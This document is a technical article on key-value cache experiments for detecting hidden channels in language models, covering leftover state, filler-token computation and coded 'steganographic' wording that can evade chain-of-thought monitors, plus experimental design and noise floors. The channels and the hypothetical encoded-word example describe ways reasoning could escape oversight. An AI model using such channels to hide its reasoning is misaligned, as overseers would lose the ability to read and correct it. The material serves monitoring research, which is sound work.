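# Key-value cache interventions for detecting hidden channels between token positions

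## What a model stores between tokens, and how it could hide information

A key-value cache stores the internal vectors, called keys and values, that a language model computes for each piece of text it processes. The model reuses them each time it produces the next piece, which saves computation. The cache also matters to AI safety, because researchers oversee models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and the cache is a second route by which earlier steps can affect later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes chain-of-thought oversight as a new and fragile opportunity.

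Key-value cache interventions are experiments on that second route. A researcher recomputes, deletes, swaps or edits the stored vectors, or rewords the text, then lets the model continue and checks whether the later output changes in a way the visible words do not account for. Interpreting the result requires knowing where the vectors come from and which later computations can use them.

### Tokens, layers and attention

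A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling routine picks one and appends it to the sequence, and the process repeats. Most large language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

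A transformer is a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its hidden vector, and every layer then updates the hidden vector at every position in two steps. An attention step brings in material from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step transforms each position's vector on its own. For the attention step the layer multiplies each hidden vector by three fixed matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It then computes

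$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax converts scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For a single position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own, scales the results, converts them to weights and adds up the values in those proportions. With two positions in view and scaled scores of 2 and 0, the weights come to about 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.88 of the first value plus 0.12 of the second. The key therefore settles how much weight a position receives, and the value is what the position passes on. Each layer runs several of these operations side by side, with different matrices. They are its attention heads.

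Vaswani and colleagues masked out later positions in the part of the network that generates text, so that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. This mask makes caching possible because a token's keys and values cannot depend on anything after it, so they stay valid once computed. Queries need no storage, since the model needs only the newest position's query to generate the next token. The cache is the full set of keys and values, at every layer, for every token so far. An entry is the part of the cache for one token position, at one layer or at all of them.

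### Prefill, decoding and the size of an entry

The model creates cache entries in two ways. In prefill, it computes the entries for all the tokens of a given text in one parallel pass. In decoding, it generates new tokens and adds their entries one at a time, because each token has to exist before the model can process it. The model doesn't need to sample the tokens of a prompt, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) points out, but it still has to compute their keys and values at all layers because later tokens attend to them. The same passage can get its entries either way. For example, the entries for a chain of thought come from decoding when the model writes it, and from prefill when a researcher pastes the finished text into a new run.

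Entries are large. The configuration file that Qwen publishes for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters, lists 36 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer (32 query heads share them, four to each), 128 numbers per vector and a 16-bit number format. With one key and one value per head, each token takes up

36 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes,

or about 147 KB. Naming the token takes far less. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 17.2, so roughly 17 bits identify any token in it. The entry is nearly 70,000 times larger than the label.

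The cache's large capacity is a poor guide to how much information a reader of the text is missing, because the model computes the cache's contents from that text.

### The cache is a function of the text

A token's number in the vocabulary selects a fixed starting vector. In each layer, the model rescales the hidden vector, multiplies it by frozen matrices to get the query, key and value, and rotates the query and key by an angle that depends only on position. Attention combines the result with entries from earlier positions, the feed-forward step applies more frozen matrices, and the next layer starts from the outcome. None of these steps draws a random number. The entries at the bottom layer therefore depend only on the tokens and the weights (the numbers that training fixed), the entries one layer up depend only on what the bottom layer produced, and so on to the top. In the notation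 of information theory, with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and weights $\theta$,

$$H(K,V \mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\theta)=0,$$

which means that someone who holds both the text and the weights has no uncertainty left about the cache.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, recomputing everything at each step in the run without the cache and always choosing the most probable token in both. The two runs produced identical tokens on all six models. Commercial servers rely on the same property for prefix caching, which *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes. A server keeps the entries for a common opening, such as a system prompt, and reuses them for any new request that begins with the same tokens.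 The shared part has to be a prefix because a token's entries depend on all the tokens before it, as *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) notes, so the same word later in a text has different entries.

Prefilling the identical full text therefore rebuilds the same cache, apart from rounding differences. A researcher who discards a model's entries and recomputes them from exactly the same tokens should see no effect, however much intermediate computation the entries held. A recomputation test is informative only if the recomputation differs from the original in some way, for example in how much earlier context the model can see.

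This also means that a model cannot privately store a random choice. In ordinary generation, randomness is used only when the sampling routine picks the next token, and that token goes into the text. No other part of the computation receives the random number.

### Secret numbers and hangman

Two papers from 2026 report experiments based on this second consequence. In Bulls-and-Cows, a host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digit and scores each guess by how many digits are in the right place and how many are right but misplaced. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) played five games against ChatGPT Voice, with the assistant as host. In every game, it announced that it had picked a number, but its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left a single possibility, 73685. When the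 experimenters guessed that number, the assistant replied that only two digits were in the right place. Asked at the end for its number, it named 34785, which conflicted with five of its seven answers.

Kocakir and Ugurdag attribute the failure to the determinism of the cache. They argue that if a model "decides" on a number without writing it down, the decision "leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware".

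Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had already generalized the argument in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose that two secret words fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses a letter that occurs in only one of them. An honest host's answer depends on its word. An agent that sees only the public conversation has the same probabilities for its reply in both cases, so it cannot be reliably right in both. To test this, Baldelli and colleagues had models host hangman for four turns and then split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. Plain chat models passed in 2 to 12 percent of runs. When the same models could keep their private reasoning from turn to turn, they passed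 in 82 to 98 percent.

The claim is right about a word picked at random and never written as a token, because nothing puts that word in the cache. Consistent answers in a guessing game are weak evidence that a model has stored a secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host with no secret number. For each guess, it randomly draws a number that fits its earlier answers and replies as if that number were the secret. It never contradicts itself, and its games last 5.92 guesses on average, the same as an honest host's.

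"No trace" is too strong for choices that are not random. Suppose that the request to think of a word leads the model to compute a strong leaning towards "planet". The cache entries then contain that leaning, and later tokens can depend on it. The leaning adds no information, since prefilling the same request would reproduce it, but it is a physical trace that an experiment could find and alter. Baldelli and colleagues report something similar: when they asked for the secret, one of their models, GPT-OSS-120B, named "planet" far more often than any other word. They also observe that a model which always takes its most probable token would arrive at a single secret for a fixed prompt. Their proof does not exclude such a host, because it compares two cases with the same conversation and different secrets, and the second case never arises for a host whose word is always "planet".

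It is harder to establish whether models hold on to a leaning of this kind. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly choose one of ten numbers and, after each turn of a guessing game, asked in a side branch which one they had chosen. They set the sampling temperature to 0 where they could, which removes nearly all randomness from the model's own replies. GPT-4o still changed its number on 43 percent of turns, and at least once in every dialogue. A simple explanation is that each turn lengthens the text, and the same deterministic function can favour a different number when applied to a longer text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects to treating the replies as readings of a stored belief, because the added question is itself new input and can produce the answer it seems to uncover. Asking the model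 therefore cannot settle what its cache entries held before the question, though intervening on those entries might.

A text can determine more than a reader is able to work out from it. For example, the expression 347 × 286 determines the product 99,242, so writing out the product adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it helps a reader who cannot multiply. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that counts only the information an observer with limited computing power can extract. Unlike Shannon information, this usable information can increase through processing. A cache holds a great deal of it, including facts recalled from the weights, and a monitor who sees only the text cannot easily reproduce it.

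### Three channels

A cache channel is any influence that earlier positions have on later tokens through key-value cache entries and that is not stated in the visible text. Its two forms are leftover state and hidden computation. A coded-text channel instead carries information in the words themselves.

Leftover state is information that cache entries keep about text no longer in view. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng et al., 2026) trained models to reason in blocks, write a short summary after each block, then drop the block and continue from the summary. The model computes the summary's entries while the full block is still in view and keeps them after the block is dropped. When the researchers recomputed these entries without the block, leaving the summary's wording unchanged, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell by 15 percentage points. This is consistent with determinism,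 because the entries are a function of all the text in view when the model computed them, including the block it later dropped.

The hangman experiments contain the opposite case, in which the model had written its choice down. Baldelli and colleagues saw Gemini 3 choose GALAXY in its reasoning. One turn later, its new reasoning gave the word as JUNGLE, so it denied that the word contained an A. Chat interfaces commonly discard reasoning between turns, and if the server then builds the next turn's cache from the remaining text alone, that cache holds no information about GALAXY. If the server instead kept entries computed while the old reasoning was in context, those entries could, in principle, preserve some information about it.

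Computation can be hidden without any deletion, because cache entries hold intermediate results that the model computed at positions whose text does not mention them. The clearest cases involve filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used sums in which the model had to recall one number and add another to it, with up to 100 dots before the answer. Moving the dots' entries from one problem into a second problem with a different recalled number raised the first problem's answer from about 96th to about 11th place among the model's candidate outputs for the second. The dots are identical in both problems, so the difference lay in the entries. In most cases the transplant spoiled the second problem's answer without fully replacing it, which still shows that the model was using the information in the dots' entries.

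A coded-text channel carries information in the choice of words or format, in a way that an ordinary reader misses. For example, a model might begin a step with "so" when an intermediate result is even and "thus" when it is odd, then recover the parity several lines later. This is also called steganography or encoded reasoning. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy, uses the second term and distinguishes it from reasoning that takes place inside the network and never appears in the chain of thought. At 17 bits per token the channel is narrow, and keeping the text natural makes it narrower. However, it can preserve a random choice, which cache entries alone cannot. A model hosting a game of hangman could pick a word at random and encode it in the phrasing of its greeting.

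The channels respond differently when a researcher prefills only the text that is still visible. Leftover state disappears because its source is gone. Hidden computation returns because the same dots after the same question produce the same entries. A code in the wording survives because the wording is kept. Hidden computation and coded wording also evade a monitor in different ways. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes a chain of thought that omits the information needed to predict a model's behaviour from one that contains it in a form readers cannot easily understand. A row of dots is an example of the first, and coded text is an example of the second.

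### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

An entry can influence only entries at higher layers. The model computes an entry at layer 10 from the hidden vector that leaves layer 9. When a later position reads that entry, it does so in the attention step of layer 10. The result goes into the hidden vector that leaves layer 10, so it can affect entries only from layer 11 upwards.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) shows the rule at work. The experiment altered a model's computation late in layer 29, after that layer's attention step, just before the model wrote a digit. The stored tensors confirmed that entries at that position changed only in layers 30 to 35, and that entries at earlier positions did not change at all. The digit came out the same, and the altered entries still affected what the model wrote after it. (The alteration came from outside the model, so this is no exception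 to determinism.)

Passing information from one position to a later one uses at least one layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so a chain of dependent results can pass from token to token through the cache at most 36 times before it reaches the top layer. To return to the first layer, the model must write a token, which the next pass takes as input. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a system can carry out between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and hidden vectors of length $D$, opaque serial depth grows as $O(L(\log T+\log D))$.

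Because of the logarithm, extra positions add very little depth. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of $11322+20\log_2 T$ elementary operations in sequence, where $T$ is the length of the text. Doubling the length adds only 20 operations to a bound of more than 11,000. A hundred dots therefore let a model work on many things in parallel but barely increase the number of steps it can perform in sequence. This limit does not apply to architectures that feed hidden vectors back to the bottom of the stack.

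The bound counts additions and multiplications, not steps of reasoning, so it is a poor guide to how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down. A model may use far fewer operations than the bound allows, or learn to use them better. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the abilities of recent frontier models without any chain of thought already cast doubt on the future of this kind of monitoring.

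The bound also assumes that the written tokens are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if they are not, a hidden path can run down from the top layer to the bottom as well as up and across, and the opaque depth rises drastically. Of the three channels, then, only coded text can support hidden reasoning of unlimited length. A later version of the measure, in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), depends on whether a point in the computation is rooted in natural language. Ordinary further training, including reinforcement learning, does not remove that status, so a model's measured depth would stay the same even if such training turned the chain of thought into a code.

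## Designing the comparison: what to change and what to hold fixed

Prefilling all the original text again rebuilds the same cache, so it cannot reveal any of the three channels. *AnchorKV* (2026) presents a method for storing part of a cache and rebuilding the rest exactly. In its tests on 1,765 examples, a small Qwen model gave identical output scores with the rebuilt cache and the original.

An informative test has to change something that prefilling the same text holds constant, and four interventions could do this. Recomputation changes the context available when the model computes the cache entries. A swap changes which run the entries come from, by replacing entries in one run (the recipient) with entries from another (the donor). Ablation deletes, masks, zeroes or blanks entries so that later tokens can't use their content. Paraphrase-and-regenerate changes the wording. The researcher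 rewords the model's text, prefills the new version and lets the model continue from it.

### The recomputation effect

Let $y$ be text that stays visible, such as a summary, and let $h$ be earlier context that the researcher takes away, such as the reasoning behind the summary. Write $C(y\mid h)$ for the entries of $y$ computed with $h$ in view, and $C(y\mid\text{nothing})$ for the entries of the same tokens computed without it. The notation leaves out anything that both arms share, such as the question. The recomputation effect is

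$$E_{\text{rec}}=\text{accuracy with }C(y\mid h)\;-\;\text{accuracy with }C(y\mid\text{nothing}),$$

where later tokens cannot read $h$ itself in either arm.

That last condition is easy to overlook. The following accuracies are invented, for a test with 200 questions.

| Invented numbers | Later tokens can read $h$ | Later tokens cannot read $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Entries of $y$ computed with $h$ in view | 82% | 74% |
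| Entries of $y$ computed without $h$ | 80% | 61% |

The top left cell is an ordinary run, and the bottom right cell is a fresh start from $y$ alone. They differ by 21 points, but 8 of those (82 to 74) come from losing access to $h$. The remaining 13 (74 to 61) are the effect of recomputing the entries of $y$. In the left-hand column, where $h$ stays readable, the same change of entries makes a difference of only 2 points because the model can still read $h$, so a comparison with $h$ readable in both arms would miss most of the channel.

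Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, ran a comparison of this form on 600 histories in which later records update earlier ones. In one history, Abe Sapien's creator is Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, until an update changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The researchers hid the outdated records and either kept the cache entries for the remaining text or rebuilt them with those records hidden. On questions about the situation before the update, Qwen3-4B answered 74.0 percent correctly with the kept entries and 32.7 percent with the rebuilt ones. On questions about the current situation, it answered 86.3 percent correctly with the kept entries and 93.7 percent with the rebuilt ones. Leftover state can therefore help or hurt depending on the question, so a test that checks only for a loss of accuracy after recomputation can miss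 it.

### The swap effect

For a swap, the natural measure is whether the recipient's answer moves towards the one the donor's entries imply. *SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026) uses such a measure on models that do their intermediate reasoning in continuous vectors instead of text. In its example, the recipient problem is that Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 balls in total. The donor problem leaves 11 red balls. If the swapped entries carry the count of red balls, the recipient should add its own 8 blue ones and answer 19.

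Write $a_r$ for the recipient's original answer (13) and $a_d$ for the donor answer (19). The swap effect is the change in the log-probability margin between them:

$$E_{\text{swap}}=\big[\log P(a_d)-\log P(a_r)\big]_{\text{swapped}}-\big[\log P(a_d)-\log P(a_r)\big]_{\text{original}}.$$

Suppose the log probabilities of 19 and 13 are −6 and −1 before the swap, and −2 and −3 after it. The margin rises from −5 to +1, an effect of 6 nats (units of natural logarithm), which multiplies the odds of 19 against 13 by about 400.

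In this example, the donor answer is the result of using the donor's red count in the recipient's problem, and it need not match the donor problem's own answer. This lets the experiment distinguish a transferred intermediate result from a final answer that the model copies.

### Which procedure can detect which channel

The table applies when the researcher carries out each procedure cleanly. "Partly" means that the channel affects the procedure's result, but something else could produce the same result.

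| Procedure | Leftover state | Hidden computation | Coded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing from all the original text | No. The prefill rebuilds it. | No. The same text yields the same intermediate results. | No. The wording stays the same. |
| Recomputing without $h$ | Yes. The new entries cannot hold traces of $h$. | Only results that drew on $h$. The visible text rebuilds the rest. | No. Both arms have the same wording. |
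| Swapping entries at positions with identical text | Yes, if the two runs had different text removed. | Yes. The text at those positions cannot explain the effect. | No. Any code in that text is the same in both runs. |
| Ablation | Partly. Later tokens may have used traces of $h$ or just the visible words. | Yes for filler tokens, which have no relevant meaning to lose. Partly elsewhere. | Partly. The code disappears together with the plain meaning. |
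| Paraphrase-and-regenerate | No, if both wordings have the same context in view. | Rarely. The model can usually redo the work over the new wording. | Yes, if the rewording destroys the code. |

Recomputing the cache entries without $h$ is the cleanest test of leftover state, but it cannot detect the other two channels when they depend only on text that remains. A negative result therefore supports only the conclusion that the original entries held no useful trace of the removed text.

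In a cache swap, the donor and recipient need identical text at the swapped positions. Otherwise, the swap moves the meaning of the visible words along with anything hidden. Even with identical text, the entries over a row of dots may hold only a copy of a number stated in the question. Showing that they hold the result of a computation requires a donor and recipient whose results differ in a way that copying cannot explain.

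Paraphrase tests need a baseline in which the original wording is prefilled in the same context, not the cache that the model built while writing. Suppose a researcher rewords a summary, prefills it without the reasoning behind it, and compares accuracy with the uninterrupted run. The drop in accuracy then combines the effects of losing any code in the wording and losing state left over from the reasoning. If the original summary is also prefilled without the reasoning, neither arm has that leftover state, so the remaining difference comes from the wording. The paraphrase may still have lowered accuracy by damaging the summary's ordinary meaning rather than by removing a code.

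### Choosing questions and donors

An intervention can reveal a channel only on questions that the model answers correctly for the right reason. Ding and colleagues therefore require the model to reach at least 80 percent accuracy on the unaltered problems, including those that supply the donor's value, and draw no conclusion about mechanism where it falls short. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) instead measure each model's accuracy on each task without any intervention (59 to 95 percent) and express later results as a share of it. Without such a baseline, researchers can't tell a weak model from a failed intervention.

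Some questions are too easy to be useful because the model can answer them without the entries. Zhou and colleagues asked the models their historical questions without the history, and Qwen3-32B still answered 41 percent correctly, presumably from facts in its weights. They repeated the analysis on the other 352 questions. Accuracy was 80 percent when they only masked the outdated records and 36 percent when they deleted the records and recomputed the cache, so the gap depended on information in the supplied text. A similar check for a chain of thought is to have the model answer from the question and the visible text alone, then set aside the items it already gets right.

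A good donor matches the recipient in everything except the quantity under test. Ding and colleagues generate arithmetic problems from templates so that they know every intermediate value. They also use donors that share only one feature with the intended donor. Some have the same final answer but reach it through different intermediate values, so a strong effect from them would suggest that the swap transferred the answer rather than an intermediate result. Others supply only some of the values needed. As a control, they replace the recipient's entries with those of a random problem from the same template and check whether the model still gives the original answer. The evidence is stronger if the matched swap has the expected effect and the random swap disrupts the answer than if only one of these happens.

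An ablation also needs a matched control, because removing any stretch of text may disturb the model. For every record they mask, Zhou and colleagues mask an equal number of tokens in an irrelevant note. But this control can fail. Llama-3.2-3B answered 146 of 240 unrelated questions correctly with everything visible, but only 8 when the researchers masked the early part of the note. Five other models answered all 240 correctly in both conditions. Reporting the results with nothing masked alongside the control makes such failures visible.

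### Lengths and positions

A swap puts each donor entry into a particular slot, so the two runs should have the same number of tokens. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues trim the longer of two prompts to match the shorter one's token count. When reasoning runs stop at different lengths, Ding and colleagues align them from the end, replacing the recipient's last few entries with the donor's last few and leaving unmatched earlier entries unchanged. With this alignment, the result depends on the rule that decides when each run stops.

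Passages with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, and deleting a passage can change how the tokenizer splits the text beside it. A researcher can avoid this change in splitting by saving the token IDs that the model originally read or wrote, and prefilling those instead of tokenizing the text again.

Position needs separate treatment, because a model uses it when it computes attention. Many current models, including Qwen3 and Llama, use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends only on the distance between them. With $R_p$ for the rotation at position $p$,

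$$\langle R_p q,\;R_{p'}k\rangle=\langle q,\;R_{p'-p}k\rangle.$$

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) uses this property to compare the same continuation after prompts of different lengths. If every token after the prompt moves by the same amount, the attention scores among those tokens keep the same form.

The property does not help if a researcher moves stored entries and does nothing else. Caches commonly store keys after rotation, so the same content has different keys at different positions, as *Still* (2026), a method for compressing caches, points out. Suppose that $h$ takes up 200 tokens and that one entry of $y$ sits at position 500. After deleting $h$, the researcher numbers new tokens as if it had never been there, so that entry belongs at position 300. If its key still has the rotation for 500, a new token at position 320 computes a score for something 180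 places ahead of it, which never happens in ordinary use. The correction removes the old rotation and applies the new one:

$$K'=R_{\text{new}}R_{\text{old}}^{-1}K,\qquad V'=V.$$

Values stay as they are because the model does not rotate them. *Compression Does Not End at Selection* (2026) notes that moved entries keep the representations computed in their original context. Re-rotation can therefore close the gap left by $h$ while preserving $C(y\mid h)$. Alternatively, the researcher can leave the gap by keeping every original position number, masking $h$, and computing $C(y\mid\text{nothing})$ at those same positions. Either way, both arms must use the same position numbers.

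Zhou and colleagues measured the two changes separately. Deleting the masked entries and re-rotating the later keys changed accuracy on historical questions by between −0.2 and +1.2 points across three models. Rebuilding the later entries at fixed positions lowered accuracy by 20 to 41 points. The large drop therefore came from the change in the entries' content rather than in their positions.

A researcher should re-rotate from the original key each time, not from an already moved copy, because every move adds a rounding error. One or two moves do little harm by comparison, but the errors build up over thousands. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), one scheme moved the same early keys about 8,100 times over a million tokens. The average drift (one minus the cosine similarity) grew from 0.0023 at 128,000 tokens to 0.19 at a million, by which point Mistral-7B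 could not retrieve any of the test facts, even though their entries were still in the cache.

None of this works for models such as GPT-2, which add a position vector to each token at the input. Position then passes through every layer along with the content, and rotating the keys cannot remove it, so the runs being compared must have equal length.

### Choosing an outcome measure

Accuracy is the easiest outcome to interpret because it shows whether the channel matters to the task, but it is coarse. If a swap raises the probability of the donor answer from 1 to 30 percent while another answer remains more likely, accuracy does not change.

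The log-probability margin picks up such shifts. To compute it, the researcher feeds each candidate answer to the model token by token, adds up the log probabilities, and takes the difference between the totals. But the margin can rise even when the correct answer becomes less likely. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, an early record gives a duration of 12 hours, and a later one changes the number to 18 and refers back to the first for the unit. Masking the first record increased the margin in favour of "18 hours" by 7 to 23 nats in all eight models tested, yet six of them gave fewer complete answers. Some answers left out the unit, and others were right but continued past the point where they should have stopped. In seven of the eight models, the log probability of the correct answer fell on average, and the margin rose because the log probability of the old answer fell further.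 Researchers can detect this problem by reporting the two log probabilities separately, along with some freely generated answers.

Accuracy can also show an effect when log probability does not. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, asked whether recomputing a cache after an edit helps more when the evidence for the answer comes after the deleted passage. Their main outcome, chosen in advance, was the log probability of the correct answer, which showed no clear effect (−0.039 nats, 95 percent interval −0.099 to 0.021). Exact-match accuracy, calculated on the questions that the models answered correctly with a clean cache, showed a benefit of 6 points (interval 2.9 to 9.3). A researcher who chose between these measures after seeing the data could report either result, so researchers should choose their main measure beforehand.

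*Reading Between the Dots* used the donor answer's rank among the model's candidate outputs to measure the effect of its filler-token swaps. Rank can reveal movement far below the top candidate, but it does not show how much probability moved. A jump from 96th to 11th place may involve very little probability if the leading candidate holds nearly all of it.

Divergence measures compare the whole next-token distribution and need no candidate answers. Total variation, for instance, is

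$$TV(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_v|p(v)-q(v)|,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. This suits a search for a channel whose content nobody has guessed. The price is that a divergence has no direction, so a shift towards the donor answer counts the same as a shift towards nonsense. It is also almost never exactly zero, because two runs that should agree differ through rounding.

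### The noise floor

The noise floor is the change in output that rounding, serving settings and sampling produce when nothing of interest has changed. A computer rounds numbers to a limited precision as it adds them, so the order of addition can change the total. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is large enough that adding 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1.

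The software that runs a model chooses the order of addition based on the size of the calculation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt at temperature 0 can therefore yield different tokens depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. Prefill and decoding also add in different orders, so a recomputation test can change the arithmetic as well as the context.

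Two papers report the size of these discrepancies in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports a typical difference of about 0.026 between runs in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format. *AnchorKV* reports differences of up to 1.25 when the same text goes through the model in two pieces instead of one. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is a typical value and the other a maximum, but both show that a nonzero difference is not enough to establish a channel. Changing the gap between two tokens' logits by 0.5 changes the odds between them by a factor of about 1.6, which can matter a great deal when the swap effect is small but does not matter when the effect is 6 nats.

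Most rounding errors don't change the chosen token, because its logit is too far above the others. Yu and colleagues rebuilt the same edited cache in two ways, by recomputing only the text after the edit and by prefilling everything. The logits differed between the two methods in all 160 cases on each of three models. The most probable first token differed in 0.6 to 8.8 percent of comparisons, and the full generated sequence differed in 2.3 to 10.7 percent. When they repeated the full prefill, the first logits were identical every time, and the generated sequences differed in only 0.8 to 1.7 percent of comparisons. Running one arm twice therefore underestimates the noise floor, because two computation paths can differ in exactly the same way on every run.

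Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared generation with and without a cache in three models. About 1 percent of tokens differed in FP16 and none in FP32, a 32-bit format, which identifies rounding as the cause. The paper also reports that the two methods produced different text in all 31,500 pairs of runs, with an average KL divergence (another distance between distributions) above 10. Rounding is a poor explanation for that figure, because the FP16 runs in the precision comparison gave about 0.11 for the same models. When runs that should agree differ this much, the cause is more likely a fault in the set-up, such as a wrong mask or position number. A researcher should find the cause before testing for hidden channels.

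Long reasoning amplifies small errors. Yuan and colleagues ran models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always taking the most probable token. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. Under another configuration the probabilities were 46.64 and 46.65 percent, so the model wrote "have" instead, and everything after it could differ. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the configurations in BF16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.7 points. On a larger set of mathematics problems, over 90 percent of the reasoning model's outputs diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

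If one run has a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 13. With only one BF16 run of that model per arm, a 15-point drop on the AIME, the size of the Memento restart effect, would be hard to distinguish from noise.

A careful recomputation experiment has three arms: entries the model wrote while decoding, entries prefilled with $h$ in view, and entries prefilled without it. All three hide $h$ from later tokens. The second arm recomputes the entries from all the original text, which is useless as a test but is the right control here. The difference between it and the decoded entries estimates the noise floor for that model and hardware. The difference between the two prefilled arms is the recomputation effect, with the change from decoding to prefill removed. Masking $h$ in place instead of deleting it keeps the calculations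 the same size.

### Repeats and pairing

Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single run without sampling. FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so they also offer a compromise that stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Otherwise, they advise sampling several answers per question and reporting the mean with error bars. For the same DeepSeek model in BF16, the spread in AIME accuracy between configurations was 1.7 points with 16 samples per question and 0.4 with 64. The improvement was less regular in other models, partly because the AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

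Sampling more answers per question does not make up for having too few questions. Answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so sixteen answers to each of 200 questions are still evidence about only 200 questions.

Pairing makes better use of the questions available. Both arms should use the same questions, the same visible tokens and the same settings, so that the analysis can compare them question by question. If $b$ of $n$ questions come out right only with $C(y\mid h)$ and $c$ come out right only with $C(y\mid\text{nothing})$, the effect is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is approximately

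$$\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

In the invented example, accuracies of 74 and 61 percent on 200 questions correspond to 148 and 122 correct answers. Suppose that 114 questions are answered correctly in both arms, 34 only in the first and 8 only in the second. The effect of 13 points then has a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.6 points if the arms are treated as unrelated samples.

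Many experiments use several versions of each question, such as paraphrases or different places for the deleted passage. Yu and colleagues calculate their intervals by repeatedly sampling the original questions with replacement, keeping all versions of a question together. Sampling the versions separately would count one question several times and make the interval too narrow.

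## Recomputing the cache under the same text

The experiment in which Kontonis and colleagues recomputed Memento's summary entries shows how a recomputation test works in practice.

### The restart experiment

In Memento's training data, a block of reasoning averages about 1,150 tokens and its summary about 194. In one example, the problem is to find the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The first summary records that b + 7 must divide 56, and the next lists the valid bases, 21 and 49.

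The experiment ran as follows, with the same trained Qwen3-8B in both arms:

1. The model writes a block, then its summary, with the block still in view.
2. In the normal arm, the serving software evicts the block, deleting its entries, and keeps the summary's entries as they are.
3. In the restart arm, the software discards the cache and prefills the problem and all the summaries so far, without any of the blocks.
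4. The model writes the next block, and the cycle repeats until it gives an answer.

Kontonis and colleagues wanted to know what a system would lose by restarting after every summary. In their post for Microsoft, they explain that such a system is much easier to build because it needs only a fresh request containing the accumulated summaries.

The two arms are guaranteed to have the same text only up to the first restart, after which the model may write a different block and then a different summary of it. The mathematics problems in the training data have a median of nine blocks, so the final accuracy reflects differences that build up over several restarts. To isolate a single recomputation, a researcher could take a finished transcript from the normal arm, rebuild one summary's entries, and compare the probability the model assigns to the same next block under the old and new entries.

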